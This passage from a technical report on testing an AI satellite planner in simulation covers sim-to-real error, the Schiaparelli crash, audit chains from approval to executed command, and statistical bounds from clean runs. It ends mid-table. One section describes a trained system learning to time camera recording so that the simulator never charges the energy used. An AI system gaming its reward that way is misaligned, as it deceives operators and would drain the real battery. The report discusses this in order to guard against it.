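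Doubling the errors from a software test would not reliably predict the errors with a real camera. At one close-range waypoint, the error was smaller with the real camera (101 millimetres) than in the software test (136 millimetres). The total change in speed, which determines how much fuel the spacecraft needs, was lower with the real camera on the long approach, because the software test produced a better estimate of the target's position and therefore more corrections. It was higher with the real camera at close range, where harsh shadows in the images and a target partly out of frame led to some large burns.

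Even a large discrepancy between software and hardware tests may not affect the decision. The last waypoint of the long approach was supposed to be 50 metres from the target, but the spacecraft missed its planned position by 3.3 kilometres in the software test and 7.6 kilometres in the hardware test. Either error is large enough to rule out using that navigation method alone for the final approach.

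Golan and colleagues ran each approach only once with each kind of camera, so some of the difference could be chance. The tests also used the same simulated motion and ideal thrusters, so a mistake in either would have affected both results. They list comparison with data from space as future work.

### The loss of Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) lander built to demonstrate a landing on Mars, crashed on 19 October 2016. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the public report of the inquiry, describes how a brief problem with one sensor led to the crash.

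The Schiaparelli lander's parachute opened normally at an altitude of 12 kilometres and a speed of 1,730 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). The lander then swung so quickly that its inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation, reached the top of its range and raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, although it was swinging back and forth. By the time the flag cleared, the software's estimate of the lander's orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the lander almost upside down in the software's calculations.

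The swinging soon died away, and the landing radar later measured the distance to the ground correctly. To turn that distance into an altitude, the software used the estimated attitude:

altitude = radar distance × cos(angle between the radar beam and straight down)

When the beam points almost straight down, the cosine is close to 1. At 165 degrees it is −0.97, so a distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of −3.9 kilometres.

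The software detected that the radar disagreed with its other estimates. After five seconds it used the radar anyway, because the lander couldn't land without it. The designers had planned for a faulty radar, but not for a faulty attitude estimate. The negative altitude met the conditions for releasing the parachute and then for switching off the thrusters. The thrusters stopped after three seconds, about 3.7 kilometres above the ground. The lander fell for another 34 seconds and hit the surface at about 150 metres per second.

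Before the flight, ESA relied on one simulator to verify the performance of the whole descent. The simulator's parachute model left out the way a canopy's area rapidly grows and shrinks at supersonic speeds, an effect that becomes severe at around Mach 2. The inquiry found that this effect alone could explain the swinging. The parachute opened at an estimated Mach 2.05, within the predicted range of 1.88 to 2.07. ESA had cancelled a drop test of the parachute, but that test would not have revealed the problem because it was to take place below the speed of sound.

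The engineers had also run Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a simulation many times with randomly varied inputs. These showed that the lander could rotate at more than 150 degrees per second. But nobody followed up that case by combining the worst plausible conditions, and the team did not treat saturation as a danger.

The sensor model also had an error. The team believed that the saturation flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when the sensor was delivered. According to an ESA statement quoted in *Schiaparelli Incident Investigation* (Thomas, 2016), the saturation lasted about one second. If the attitude error grew steadily over that second, a 15-millisecond flag would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees instead of 165. Hardware tests missed the longer duration because the test bench could not feed simulated motion to the sensor. Engineers used the sensor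 there only to check its electrical connections and the signs of its readings.

Tolker-Nielsen concludes that Schiaparelli would probably have landed safely with a 15-millisecond flag, and that its other weaknesses would probably never have been discovered. A successful landing would have seemed to confirm a parachute model that was seriously wrong.

### Systems that exploit the simulator's errors

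Simulator errors do more damage when a system searches for plans that score well in the simulator. Suppose a planner compares 100 schedules that would all leave the real battery at 42 watt-hours, and picks the one with the highest predicted charge. If the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 watt-hour, the largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 watt-hours. The chosen schedule will therefore typically appear to leave about 44.5 watt-hours. With 1,000 schedules, the overestimate rises to about 3.2 watt-hours.

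A simulator can match past telemetry well and still overrate the planner's choices. Human operators chose the schedules behind that telemetry, whereas the planner searches hundreds of options for the highest simulated score. Engineers should therefore also measure the simulator's errors on schedules that the planner selects. At first they can do this only by comparing it with a more detailed simulator, because the satellite has never carried out those schedules.

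Training in a simulator can make the problem worse. Suppose the simulator updates the battery level once a minute and subtracts energy for the camera only if the camera is on at that moment. A system rewarded for images could learn to start recording just after each update and stop just before the next, so that the simulator never subtracts the energy used. This requires no intention to cheat, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward. On the real satellite, recording this way would drain the battery.

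Varying the simulator's parameters from run to run, called domain randomisation when used in training, makes some of these errors harder to exploit. If the load varies between 16 and 22 watts, a plan that works only at 18 watts will often fail, and if the battery updates come at random times, the recording trick stops working reliably. However, ranges that are too narrow may miss the true value, and ranges that are too wide can produce a planner that rejects almost every imaging pass.

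Varying parameters also can't add physics that the model lacks. No setting in Schiaparelli's parachute model could have made the canopy's area oscillate. Tolker-Nielsen calls Monte Carlo results meaningless when an underlying model is not representative enough. The inquiry recommended changing each influential parameter by a set amount to measure its effect, then studying the worst plausible combination. It also recommended searching for important influences missing from the list of parameters.

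A second simulator can reveal missing physics if its builders made different assumptions. During the inquiry, NASA and JPL simulated Schiaparelli's parachute with their own detailed model, and in a significant number of runs the lander rotated fast enough to saturate the sensor. NASA's wind tunnel tests and earlier flights also suggested that engineers should expect such violent motion. This shows that engineers outside the project had a model capable of revealing the danger, but the investigators already knew what to look for, so a comparison before launch might not have prevented the crash.

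Two simulators can still agree because they share a mistake. If both take the 18-watt load from the same design document, both will miss the extra power that the heaters use, so the builders need independent data as well as independent code. Engineers should also reserve the second simulator for testing. If they adjust the planner until it passes there too, it may end up exploiting the errors in both.

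### What analysts have to report

Someone who receives only a simulated result can't see any of these weaknesses. NASA's standard, now in edition NASA-STD-7009B, requires analysts to disclose them. It applies to simulations used for decisions that could significantly affect human safety or mission success, but it binds a project only if NASA's directives for that project require it. Analysts grade the simulator on five factors and each use of it on six more.

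| What analysts grade | Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator | Data pedigree | Where the data used to build it came from |
| | Verification | Whether it follows its design and solves its equations accurately |
| | Validation | How well it matches the real system |
| | Development technical review | What reviewers found during development |
| | Development process and product management | How developers controlled versions and changes |
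| The results | Use assessment | Whether this use is among the approved ones |
| | Input pedigree | Where the inputs came from, such as the latest battery reading |
| | Uncertainty characterisation | What could make the result wrong, and by how much |
| | Results robustness | Whether small changes in the inputs change the result |
| | Use and analysis technical review | What reviewers found in this use of the simulator |
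| | Use process and product management | How analysts controlled the runs and their records |

According to *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by the software company Validas, the grades run from 0, for insufficient evidence, to 4. NASA does not set a minimum grade. Each project chooses its own thresholds, and the analysts report any gap between the threshold and the grade.

Averaging the grades would be misleading. A simulator with a 4 for verification and a 0 for validation would average 2 on those factors, even though nobody had shown that it resembles the real vehicle. Singh and colleagues instead propose a weakest-link rule, under which a claim is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. Schiaparelli's descent simulator, for example, combined many smaller models, and in Tolker-Nielsen's words, a mistake in any one of them "can ruin everything".

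A report to decision-makers must also include:

- warnings about unmet acceptance criteria, broken assumptions, exceeded limits, error messages and known defects, each with an estimate of its effect
- the uncertainty in the results and how the analysts estimated it
- the findings of any technical reviews
- the qualifications of the people who built and used the simulator
- the risks of relying on the results, and the reasons for accepting them.

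These rules require openness more than accuracy. Analysts can describe the uncertainty in numbers or in words, or state that they have no estimate. They must record any sensitivity analysis they perform, but the standard doesn't require one. A project could therefore comply with a poor simulator, as long as its analysts reported that the simulator was poor.

Reporting a simulator's known errors can change a decision. An imaging pass looks acceptable to a flight controller who sees only a predicted minimum of 41 watt-hours, but the controller has good reason to refuse it if the report adds that predictions near the lower limit have been 1.5 watt-hours too high.

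## What links an authority decision to an executed result?

Suppose a flight controller approves the flood pass at 13:40 and finds images of the valley in the archive that evening. The approval may have led to the images, or the satellite may have taken them under an older schedule. To tell which, engineers need a chain of records from the planner's proposal to the measured effect, with each record identifying the next. In a non-actuating trial, the early records are real and the later ones are simulated.

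### The chain for one imaging pass

In this example, the planner makes its proposal at 13:20, the ground station sends the commands at 14:05, and the camera starts recording at 14:10.

| Link | Record | What joins it to the next | How it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The planner's output, before any other program changes it | Hash of the proposal | Somebody edits the plan and keeps only the edited version |
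| State and evidence | Battery reading, forecast and simulator version, with their times | Hash of these files, copied into the decision | The reading is old or wrong |
| Authority decision | The person or rule that decided, with scope, conditions and expiry | Hash of the approved commands | The approval has expired or covers an earlier version |
| Command bytes | The exact packets | Identifier in each packet | The translator shortens the recording |
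| Transmission | The ground station's log of what it sent and when | The same packet identifier | The contact fails, or the station sends a packet twice |
| Acceptance on board | Acceptance report | The same packet identifier | The report gets lost, or two commands share an identifier |
| Start and completion | Start and completion reports | Time on the satellite's clock | The satellite deletes a stored command, or reports success after a weak check |
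| Measured effect | Camera current, battery charge and images | Time of each measurement | The telemetry repeats the command instead of measuring its effect |
| Comparison | The forecast saved before the pass, beside the measured values | Hash of the original proposal, which closes the chain | Somebody updates the forecast after the pass |

The packet identifiers follow the European Cooperation for Space Standardization's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (ECSS-E-ST-70-41C, 2016). ECSS develops common standards for ESA, national space agencies and European industry. In its packet standard, an identifier combines a number for the program that sent the command, a number for the on-board application that should carry it out, and a sequence count.

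ECSS notes that these identifiers can repeat during tests or when the sequence count wraps round to zero, so engineers need to log the time as well. A simulated application can also have the same number as the real one. A completion report from a simulator might then look exactly like one from the satellite, and someone searching the archive could mistake a simulated command for a real one. Trial software should therefore label every record as real or simulated when creating it.

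The sender's number identifies a program, so only the ground records can show who approved the command. No identifier links the satellite's reports to the physical effect. A battery reading, for example, contains no command number, so engineers have to match it to the reports by time and by what they know about the satellite.

### What the approval covers

A controller reads a plan that a translator converts into packets for the satellite. If the translator shortens the recording without warning, as in the earlier example, the satellite will carry out a different pass from the one the controller approved. Engineers can prevent this by translating the plan before the controller approves it and including a hash of the resulting packets in the approval. Just before transmission, a program recalculates the hash and rejects any packets that don't match.

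Ground software may need to fill in the sequence count, checksum and security fields after the approval. The hash should therefore cover only the parts that no longer change, and the transmission log should store it beside the final packets. If engineers edit a plan before sending it, as JPL's did with the AI-planned Mars drive, they need to keep both versions. Otherwise, reviewers will credit or blame the planner for the engineers' changes.

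An approval is also different from the onboard security check. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard on designing spacecraft that operators can control safely, defines authorization as the right of an authenticated entity to perform a function. A valid key lets a sender issue any command it is authorized to send, so it doesn't show that anyone approved this particular pass.

An approval for the pass might look like this:

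| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Decision | Approve, at 13:40 |
| Decided by | Flight controller on duty |
| Scope | One imaging pass, four commands |
| Approved commands | Hash of the four packets |
| Evidence | Battery reading from 12:46, forecast of 80% charge at the start of the pass |
| Valid until | 14:15 |
| Required state | At least 78% charge at the start of the pass |

When a rule makes the decision instead of a person, the record should include the rule's version, because a later version could reject the same proposal.

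### An approval that goes stale

The last field in that approval matters most in the earlier example of the 100 watt-hour battery. The pass and the eclipse together use 18 watt-hours, so a satellite that starts at 80% ends at 62%, just above the 60% floor. If a heater runs longer than forecast and the battery is at 77% when the pass starts, it ends at 59%, below the floor.

Almost everything in the chain still looks correct. The right person approved the pass, the packets match their hash, and the approval is valid for another few minutes. The problem is the battery's charge, which the required state covers but the expiry time does not. The minimum charge plus the energy for the pass and the eclipse comes to 78%, so the satellite should not start the pass at 77%. If the energy estimate of 18 watt-hours could be 1.5 watt-hours too low, the required charge should be 79.5%.

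The ground can check this field at 14:05, using live telemetry. After the contact ends at 14:08, only the satellite can check it. ECSS's packet standard allows for this with preconditions, which the on-board software tests before it starts a command. If a precondition fails, the software stops processing the command and reports a failed start. However, engineers define preconditions for a type of command, and the 78% threshold applies to one pass, so they would have to put the threshold in the command itself or in an on-board setting.

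The check must come before the satellite turns its solar panels away from the Sun, so it belongs to the first of the four commands. The other three must also depend on it. Otherwise, if the check blocks the turn but not the recording, the camera will still use the energy to record whatever it is facing.

ECSS's operability standard also limits the damage when such checks fail. It requires that no single command can cause the loss of the mission, even if the satellite executes it at the wrong time or in the wrong configuration. For a mission-critical function, designers can require two commands, one to arm it and another to fire it. An approval for such a function needs to cover both commands and should include a limit on how long the satellite may stay armed if the second command never arrives.

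### The authorization event

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, proposes a standard record for decisions of this kind, called the authorization event. It is meant for robots, vehicles and other machines under the control of large AI models. With the time subscripts left out, the formula is:

ρ = G(a, s, C, e)

ξ = (o, a, s, C, e, ρ, f)

The system proposes an action a. The function G takes a, the estimated state of the world s, the constraints C and the runtime evidence e, such as sensor health, and returns a decision ρ. The decision is to authorize, modify or block the action, fall back to a safer one, or escalate. The full event ξ also includes the history of observations o and the fallback action f, which may be empty.

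For the imaging pass, a is the set of four commands, s includes the 80% charge, C includes the 60% floor, e includes the age of the battery reading, and ρ is "authorize". Or calls an authorization a "silent failure" if the same function would have refused it given the true state, or if the evidence for it was too weak. A pass that starts at 77% fits this description, because the satellite reports no error and keeps operating.

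Or gives the example of a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, which needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. A pallet blocks its view, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor. The instruction passes a check because moving to a pallet is harmless. The motor controller may also accept the command if it uses an outdated map. The robot stops in time only if something checks whether the evidence about its surroundings is good enough.

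Every term in the event refers to the same moment. This suits a robot that decides and acts within a fraction of a second, but the controller approves the imaging pass half an hour before it starts. The 80% in the record is a forecast. The formula has no separate term for how long the approval lasts or which later state would cancel it.

The formula also ends at the decision, with no term for the bytes, their transmission, the machine's response or the measured effect. An archive of 10,000 complete authorization events could show that a system decided carefully each time, but not whether the machine moved. Engineers can use the event for the first three links and add the others, because Or presents it as a way to compare different systems, not as a full record of an operation. As founder and chief executive of STATE16, a company in this area, Or may have a commercial interest in the paper's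 conclusion that existing safety methods leave a gap at this point.

### Reports from the satellite

After transmission, the evidence has to come from the satellite. ECSS's packet standard defines four kinds of verification report, each with a success and a failure version.

| Report | What success shows | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The command passed the application's first checks, for example that it arrived intact and the service it needs was available | That the satellite will start it, or that it suits the battery's present charge |
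| Start | The preconditions for this type of command were met | Anything outside those preconditions |
| Progress | The conditions for one step were met | That later steps will succeed |
| Completion | The checks defined for the end of the command passed | That the command had its intended effect |

A separate report covers commands that fail on the way to the right application, for instance because its device is switched off.

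The completion report is the easiest to misread. ECSS warns that success at this stage "does not necessarily mean that the request execution is successful". It means only that the checks the designers defined have passed, and there may be very few of them. For example, if the command "start recording" writes a value to the camera's control register, and the only completion check is that the write worked, the satellite will report a successful completion even if the camera has lost power.

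Missing reports are hard to interpret too. The sender sets flags in each command to request success reports, and the satellite sends only the ones requested. It reports a failed acceptance, start or completion regardless of the flags. If there is no completion report, the sender may not have asked for one, the command may never have arrived, or the report may be waiting for the next contact. Execution reporting is also optional, so some missions have only acceptance reports. Before a trial or a flight, engineers should list the reports they expect for each command so they can tell whether one is missing or was never due.

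Stored commands can also cause confusion because they are scheduled and executed separately. The imaging pass starts two minutes after the contact ends, so at 14:05 the ground has to send a command that adds the other four commands to the satellite's schedule. The satellite can accept, start and complete that command by 14:06, but the completion report shows only that the pass is in the schedule. The recording command, which the satellite releases at 14:10, has its own identifier and reports.

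Operators can switch off a group of scheduled commands, for example while they investigate a fault. If a command is still switched off at its release time, the satellite deletes it without executing it, and the ECSS packet standard doesn't require any notice to the ground. The log would then contain an approval, a transmission and a successful completion report for the schedule update, but there would be no images.

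A single command can also shift everything in the schedule by the same amount of time. If an operator moves the schedule ten minutes later to make room for another activity, the approved pass starts at 14:20. The recording command's bytes haven't changed, so their hash still matches, but by then the satellite has moved about 4,500 kilometres along its orbit and is far from the valley.

To catch both problems, engineers can ask for a detailed schedule report, if the mission supports it. This report contains each stored command in full with its release time, so a program can compare it with the approval. A summary report contains only release times and identifiers, which is enough to find a shifted pass but not a changed duration. Neither report shows the order of commands scheduled for the same moment, because the packet standard does not define that order. "Turn to the valley" and "start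 recording" should therefore never have the same release time.

### The light at Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shows how much can depend on whether a command takes effect. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, recounts that a feedwater pump failed there on 28 March. The reactor's cooling system could no longer get rid of its heat, so the pressure rose until a relief valve opened. Control Global's *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?* reports that when the pressure dropped, the control system signalled the valve to close, but the valve stayed open.

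The control room's status light for this valve followed the signal to the solenoid, the electromagnet that works the valve, because the valve had no switch to detect its position. The light was also hidden from the operators' view. They did not know the valve was stuck open, and the reactor kept losing cooling water. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Safety Relief Valves Fail to Provide Safety or Relief*, this loss led to overheating that damaged the core.

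The light accurately recorded the command but gave no evidence of the valve's position, because it would have looked the same whether the valve had closed or jammed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Task II.D* records that the agency's action plan after the accident included any design changes needed for "positive indication of valve position". Control Global recommends going further, with an alarm whenever the valve's measured position conflicts with the signal.

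Satellite telemetry can have the same flaw. If the on-board software sets a value to "camera on" when it sends the command, that value will read "on" even when the camera is dead. ECSS's operability standard requires status information, especially the state of switches, to come from direct measurements. Operators must be able to work out the satellite's status without knowing which commands it has received. For mission-critical functions, the standard requires at least two independently obtained measurements.

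For the imaging pass, engineers could measure the camera's current and the amount of new data in its memory. A rise in current shows that the camera has power, and new data shows that it is recording. Both could happen with the lens pointing at the sea, so only the images and an attitude measurement can confirm the target.

The measurements also need accurate times. A telemetry packet created at 14:30 may contain a battery reading from 14:21, and ECSS requires that operators can recover the time of each measurement. If the satellite samples the battery every ten minutes, it can miss the lowest charge. For important values that change faster than the telemetry samples them, the standard requires the satellite to record the event and report it later.

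### Did the command cause the result?

With a trustworthy measurement, engineers can compare the pass with its forecast. In the stale approval, the forecast minimum was 62% and the measured one is 59%. The difference of three percentage points could come from the simulator's energy model or from the outdated starting charge. To find out, engineers rerun the simulator from the measured starting charge of 77%. If it predicts 59%, the energy model was right and the outdated starting charge caused the whole difference. If the rerun predicted 59% but the measured minimum were 57.5%, the starting charge would account for three points of the difference and the model for 1.5. Engineers can address the starting-charge error with a better check before the pass and the model error by improving the simulator.

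This comparison needs the forecast the controller received. If the simulator recalculates its forecasts as new telemetry arrives, the stored value may have changed to 59% by the time anyone checks it, and the command will seem to have been approved despite a forecast breach of the floor.

A good result that matches its forecast may still have had another cause. Suppose a planner proposes switching off a heater at 15:00, just as the satellite returns to sunlight, and a controller sends the command. Half an hour later, the battery charge has risen from 62% to 74%, as the simulator predicted. But the simulator also predicts 73% without the command. The sunlight accounts for about 11 of the 12 points, and a model error of 1.5 points could hide the heater's effect or show an effect that doesn't exist.

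The heater's current is better evidence because fewer things affect it. If it falls to zero within a second of the start report, the command probably switched the heater off. A thermostat might still have done so at the same moment, or another on-board program might have sent a command. ECSS requires every command packet to identify its source, which helps engineers tell whether another program sent one. For a command from the on-board schedule, however, the source is the ground, even if the ground sent it days earlier. Engineers therefore have to check what else was in the schedule.

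The same reasoning applies to bad results. A battery that drops below its floor after an imaging pass may have a failing cell, and might have dropped that low without the pass. Repetition makes the cause clearer. If the heater's current falls within a second of the command on 40 occasions, at different temperatures and points in the orbit, coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation.

### What a hash can prove

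A hash protects this chain against later changes. Engineers can extend the protection from single files to the whole log by including the previous hash in each new one:

hₖ = H(recordₖ, hₖ₋₁)

Here H is the function that calculates the hash, and hₖ is the hash of the kth record. If somebody changes the 13:40 approval, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. But a person who controls the whole log can change the approval and recalculate all the later hashes. To guard against this, engineers can regularly send the latest hash to another organisation, which only has to keep it. They should send the forecast's hash before the pass begins, because a hash made the next day could be of a forecast that somebody had already altered.

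The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027*, an opinion article about military satellites, calls for an immutable, cryptographically secured record of every autonomous decision a vehicle makes while it can't reach the ground. Commanders would audit the record once contact returned. These protections would make it hard to alter the account of a disputed manoeuvre.

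An unaltered log can still contain a wrong reading. If a faulty sensor reads 80% when the battery holds 77%, the log will preserve the wrong number. Under ECSS's definitions, data integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed the data without permission, and data origin authentication confirms that the data came from the claimed source. The faulty reading could pass both tests. To find the error, engineers need another measurement. For example, they could compare a charge estimate based on the battery's voltage with one based on the current that has flowed in and out.

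A chain of hashes can't reveal an event that nobody logged. If the planner makes three proposals and the software records only the one that worked, the log will be intact but misleading. Numbering the proposals inside the planner exposes such gaps, since a log that goes from proposal 41 to proposal 44 is missing two.

### Which links a trial can test

| Link | In a non-actuating trial |
|---|---|
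| Proposal and evidence | Real, if the planner gets the data it would have in service |
| Authority decision | Real, if controllers review proposals as they would in service |
| Command bytes | Real, if the trial uses the mission's own translator |
| Transmission | Simulated |
| Acceptance, start and completion | Simulated, or produced by flight software on a simulator or test bench |
| Measured effect | Simulated, except that shadow mode shows the real effects of the operators' commands |
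| Comparison | Between two simulated results, unless the operators happen to send the same commands |

Comparing the forecast with the "measured" result is meaningless if the same simulator produces both. Controllers may also review proposals less carefully when they know that nothing will be sent, approving in ten seconds what they would otherwise study for five minutes. The time they spend on each decision is therefore worth recording.

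Simulator records can be very useful for understanding decisions. In *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026), a simulated drone searches for targets such as a mobile radar while the software logs the drone's motion, the objects it recognises and the decisions it makes. The researchers can use these logs to work out when and why the drone made a decision, and whether a mistake began in its vision or its reasoning. The logs do not show how a real drone would have carried out the decisions.

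A trial can also test the chain itself by breaking it on purpose. Engineers could change one byte in a packet after its approval, let an approval expire, set the simulated charge to 77%, reuse an identifier, or switch off a group of scheduled commands just before its release time. Each fault should either stop the command or leave a gap that a reviewer can find. The reviewer should be someone who didn't plant the faults and should work only from the logs.

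### Showing that nothing was sent

After a non-actuating trial, engineers should be able to show that none of the system's commands reached the satellite. The no-op test described earlier shows only whether the barriers work when engineers try them, not what happened during the other three weeks of a trial. A lack of verification reports isn't enough either, because the satellite sends success reports only on request, and operators can disable them.

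Counters on the satellite are better evidence. The 2016 packet standard defines none for its verification reports, but a draft revision, ECSS's *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization* (2024), adds counts of the commands that pass and fail at routing, acceptance, start and completion. Bourdoux, Mevi and Peña Hidalgo (2025) still called the revision "upcoming" in their October conference talk, *Telemetry and telecommand packet utilization*. But many satellites already have their own command counters.

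The engineers can extend the count check from the no-op test to the whole trial. If the accepted count rises by 412 over three weeks, the operators should be able to account for 412 commands, each with its own approval and transmission record. The rejected count has to match the records too. If a counter restarts from zero when the computer reboots, the engineers need a reading from just before each reboot, or they can't check the count for the period between the last reading and the reboot.

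Even if the totals match, one of the operators' commands could have been lost and one of the planner's could have taken its place. Matching individual identifiers makes such a substitution much less likely to go unnoticed. Giving the planner its own sender number also helps, because any report from the real satellite addressed to that number is an immediate alarm. However, commands that the planner passed through the operators' software could carry the operators' number instead.

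Some commands bypass the software that counts commands. Satellites have emergency commands that go straight to the hardware, so that operators can restart a computer that has crashed. ECSS's operability standard does not require an acceptance report for commands that hardware alone carries out, and a software counter may miss them. For these commands, engineers have to rely on the transmitter's log and direct measurements of the switches that the commands control.

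A command can also arrive during the trial but take effect afterward. The last check is therefore a detailed report of the on-board schedule, which should contain only commands that the operators put there. For example, a forgotten imaging pass scheduled for the following Tuesday would not turn on the camera or use the battery until then.

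## How much confidence can simulated runs give?

Simulated runs without a failure can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. A planner that completes 3,000 simulated orbits without breaking a limit could still have a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 orbits, because such a fault would go undetected in about 55% of trials that size.

### The bound from clean runs

Let p be the probability that the system fails in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all n of them succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

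(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hobbs and colleagues ran eight hardware-in-the-loop tests before their flight, and eight clean runs would give a limit of 31%. The limit falls to 0.1% with 3,000 clean runs and to 0.01% with about 30,000.

This result is usually called a 95% confidence bound. If p were above the bound, fewer than 5% of such trials would finish without a failure. That is different from a 95% probability that p is below the bound, which would also depend on what the engineers knew about the system beforehand.

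The method still works if some runs fail. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) uses the general version, in which the bound is the highest failure probability p that gives at least a 5% chance of k or fewer failures in n runs. One failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%.

### What the bound assumes

The runs must be independent. If engineers simulate 30 orbits 100 times each, changing only the sensor noise, they have 3,000 runs, but if success depends mostly on the orbit, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent runs. The bound on the failure rate is then nearer 10% than 0.1%. *Temporal Attention-Enhanced Mixture-of-Experts Guidance for Multi-Revolution Low-Thrust Rendezvous* (2026) tests a spacecraft guidance system on the same 600 missions, with the same noise samples, in every test condition. This makes the conditions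 easier to compare, but five conditions would still sample only 600 missions.

The system must also stay the same throughout the runs. In *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), the researchers finished tuning a spacecraft controller before testing it in 1,000 runs, and did no further training during them. They compared configurations of the controller over only 25 runs each. Even 25 runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of 11% on the failure rate.

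The scenarios must occur in the trial as often as they would in service, because the mix of scenarios can greatly change the measured failure rate. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) lists results for one version of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision, on three sets of simulated encounters. Aircraft came dangerously close in 0.017% of encounters in one set, 0.036% in another and 1.9% in the third, so the highest rate was about 100 times the lowest.

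The check for failures must be correct. If it misses a quarter of them, 3,000 apparently clean runs give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.13% instead of 0.1%. The definition of failure also matters. *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications* (Chen, Bastani and Tsao, 1995) counts a request as a success only if the system plans and executes a response before the deadline, so a planner with no bugs can still fail because its search takes too long.

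### More runs don't remove simulator error

Extra runs measure the simulated failure rate more precisely, but they don't show how much the simulator's behavior differs from the satellite's. To draw conclusions about the satellite, engineers also need a limit on that difference.

Call the complete record of a run, with every state, reading and command, a history. For any set of histories, the simulator and the real world each have some probability of producing a history in that set. The total variation distance is the largest gap between those two probabilities, over all possible sets. The histories that contain a failure are one such set, so:

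real failure probability ≤ simulated failure probability + total variation distance

If the engineers assume a distance of 0.02, 3,000 clean runs give a bound of 0.1% + 2%, or 2.1%.

| Clean runs | Bound in the simulator | Bound on the satellite, if the distance is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 2.01% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 2.0001% |

After the first few thousand runs, almost all of the bound comes from the assumed distance. The 95% confidence doesn't cover that assumption.

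Engineers rarely know the distance, because measuring it takes real histories with the new system in control, and a non-actuating trial produces none. If an event happens on 2% of real orbits but never in the simulator, engineers would need 149 real orbits for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Small errors also add up. If each step of the simulation adds a distance of 0.0002, the total after 100 steps could be 0.02.

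Total variation is also a very strict measure. If a simulator without random noise always overstates the battery charge by 0.01 watt-hours, no simulated history exactly matches a real one. The distance is then 1, its maximum, so even this harmless error makes the bound useless. Engineers can get a more useful limit by comparing only the quantity that decides success, such as the lowest battery charge, but they have to compare its extremes as well as its average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives sample data in which simulated delays are on average 3.7 units shorter than real ones, while the simulated 95th percentile is 14.1 units too low.

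*Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) defines the gap between simulator and machine as the largest difference between them over all starting states and inputs, but describes finding it as probably impossible. The method therefore samples states and inputs and takes the largest difference observed. With 59 comparisons, engineers could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of further comparisons, drawn in the same way, would show no larger difference, but the rest could show a much larger one.

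*Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation* (2022) measures the error of each component's model separately, then calculates how those errors could combine in the whole system. This suits satellites because engineers can test a battery or a camera on a bench. *SPiDR* (2025), a method for training robots in simulation, guarantees safety if the simulator is close enough to reality, but practitioners use their knowledge of the machine to set the range of possible errors.

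### After a failure

Suppose a planner fails in 30 of 3,000 scenarios, and the engineers revise it until it passes all 3,000. The 0.1% bound doesn't apply to this rerun, because the engineers designed the new version to pass it. In the worst case, they have added 30 special rules, one for each failure, and the planner still fails in 1% of new scenarios. The rerun shows only that the revisions fixed the 30 failures without causing new ones in the other 2,970 scenarios.

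To get a valid bound, engineers need a held-out set of scenarios that nobody has used to develop or choose the system. They run the final version on it once. If they revise the system after that, they need a new set, as with the eclipses that tested the battery model. Generating new simulated scenarios may require only new random seeds, but recorded faults from real satellites are much harder to replace.

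Engineers can test several versions on one held-out set if they choose the versions beforehand and allow for the extra chances of a lucky result. With ten versions, they can replace 0.05 in the formula with 0.005. The bound for any version with 3,000 clean runs is then 0.18% instead of 0.1%.

Further tests can change which version looks best. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), an AI agent ran 57 experiments to develop a controller for spacecraft rendezvous. The researchers then compared the two leading candidates on ten new random seeds and chose a smaller network because its results were more reproducible.

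Clean runs of an old version don't automatically count as evidence for a new one. Hobbs and colleagues found an error in their network's waypoint calculation only when they tested it on the flight processor, after many simulations on ordinary computers. Repeating the tests after each change can take a long time. The developers of ACAS X spent 15 months alternating between simulation and software changes (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

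### Searching for failures

Random runs are a slow way to find rare failures. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) gives an example with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. Each campaign had 4,000 samples, and 29 of the 30 campaigns contained no failures.

Engineers use combinatorial testing to look for failures that occur when particular conditions coincide. They list the factors that could matter and a few values for each, then decide how many factors to combine at a time. Software such as ACTS or PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), generates a covering array, a set of tests that includes every such combination of values at least once.

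For example, four factors with three values each have 81 possible combinations, but nine tests can cover every pair of values:

| Test | Battery | Ground contact | Star tracker | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | New | On time | Normal | Empty |
| 2 | New | Late | Glare | Half full |
| 3 | New | Missed | Stuck | Full |
| 4 | Worn | On time | Glare | Full |
| 5 | Worn | Late | Stuck | Empty |
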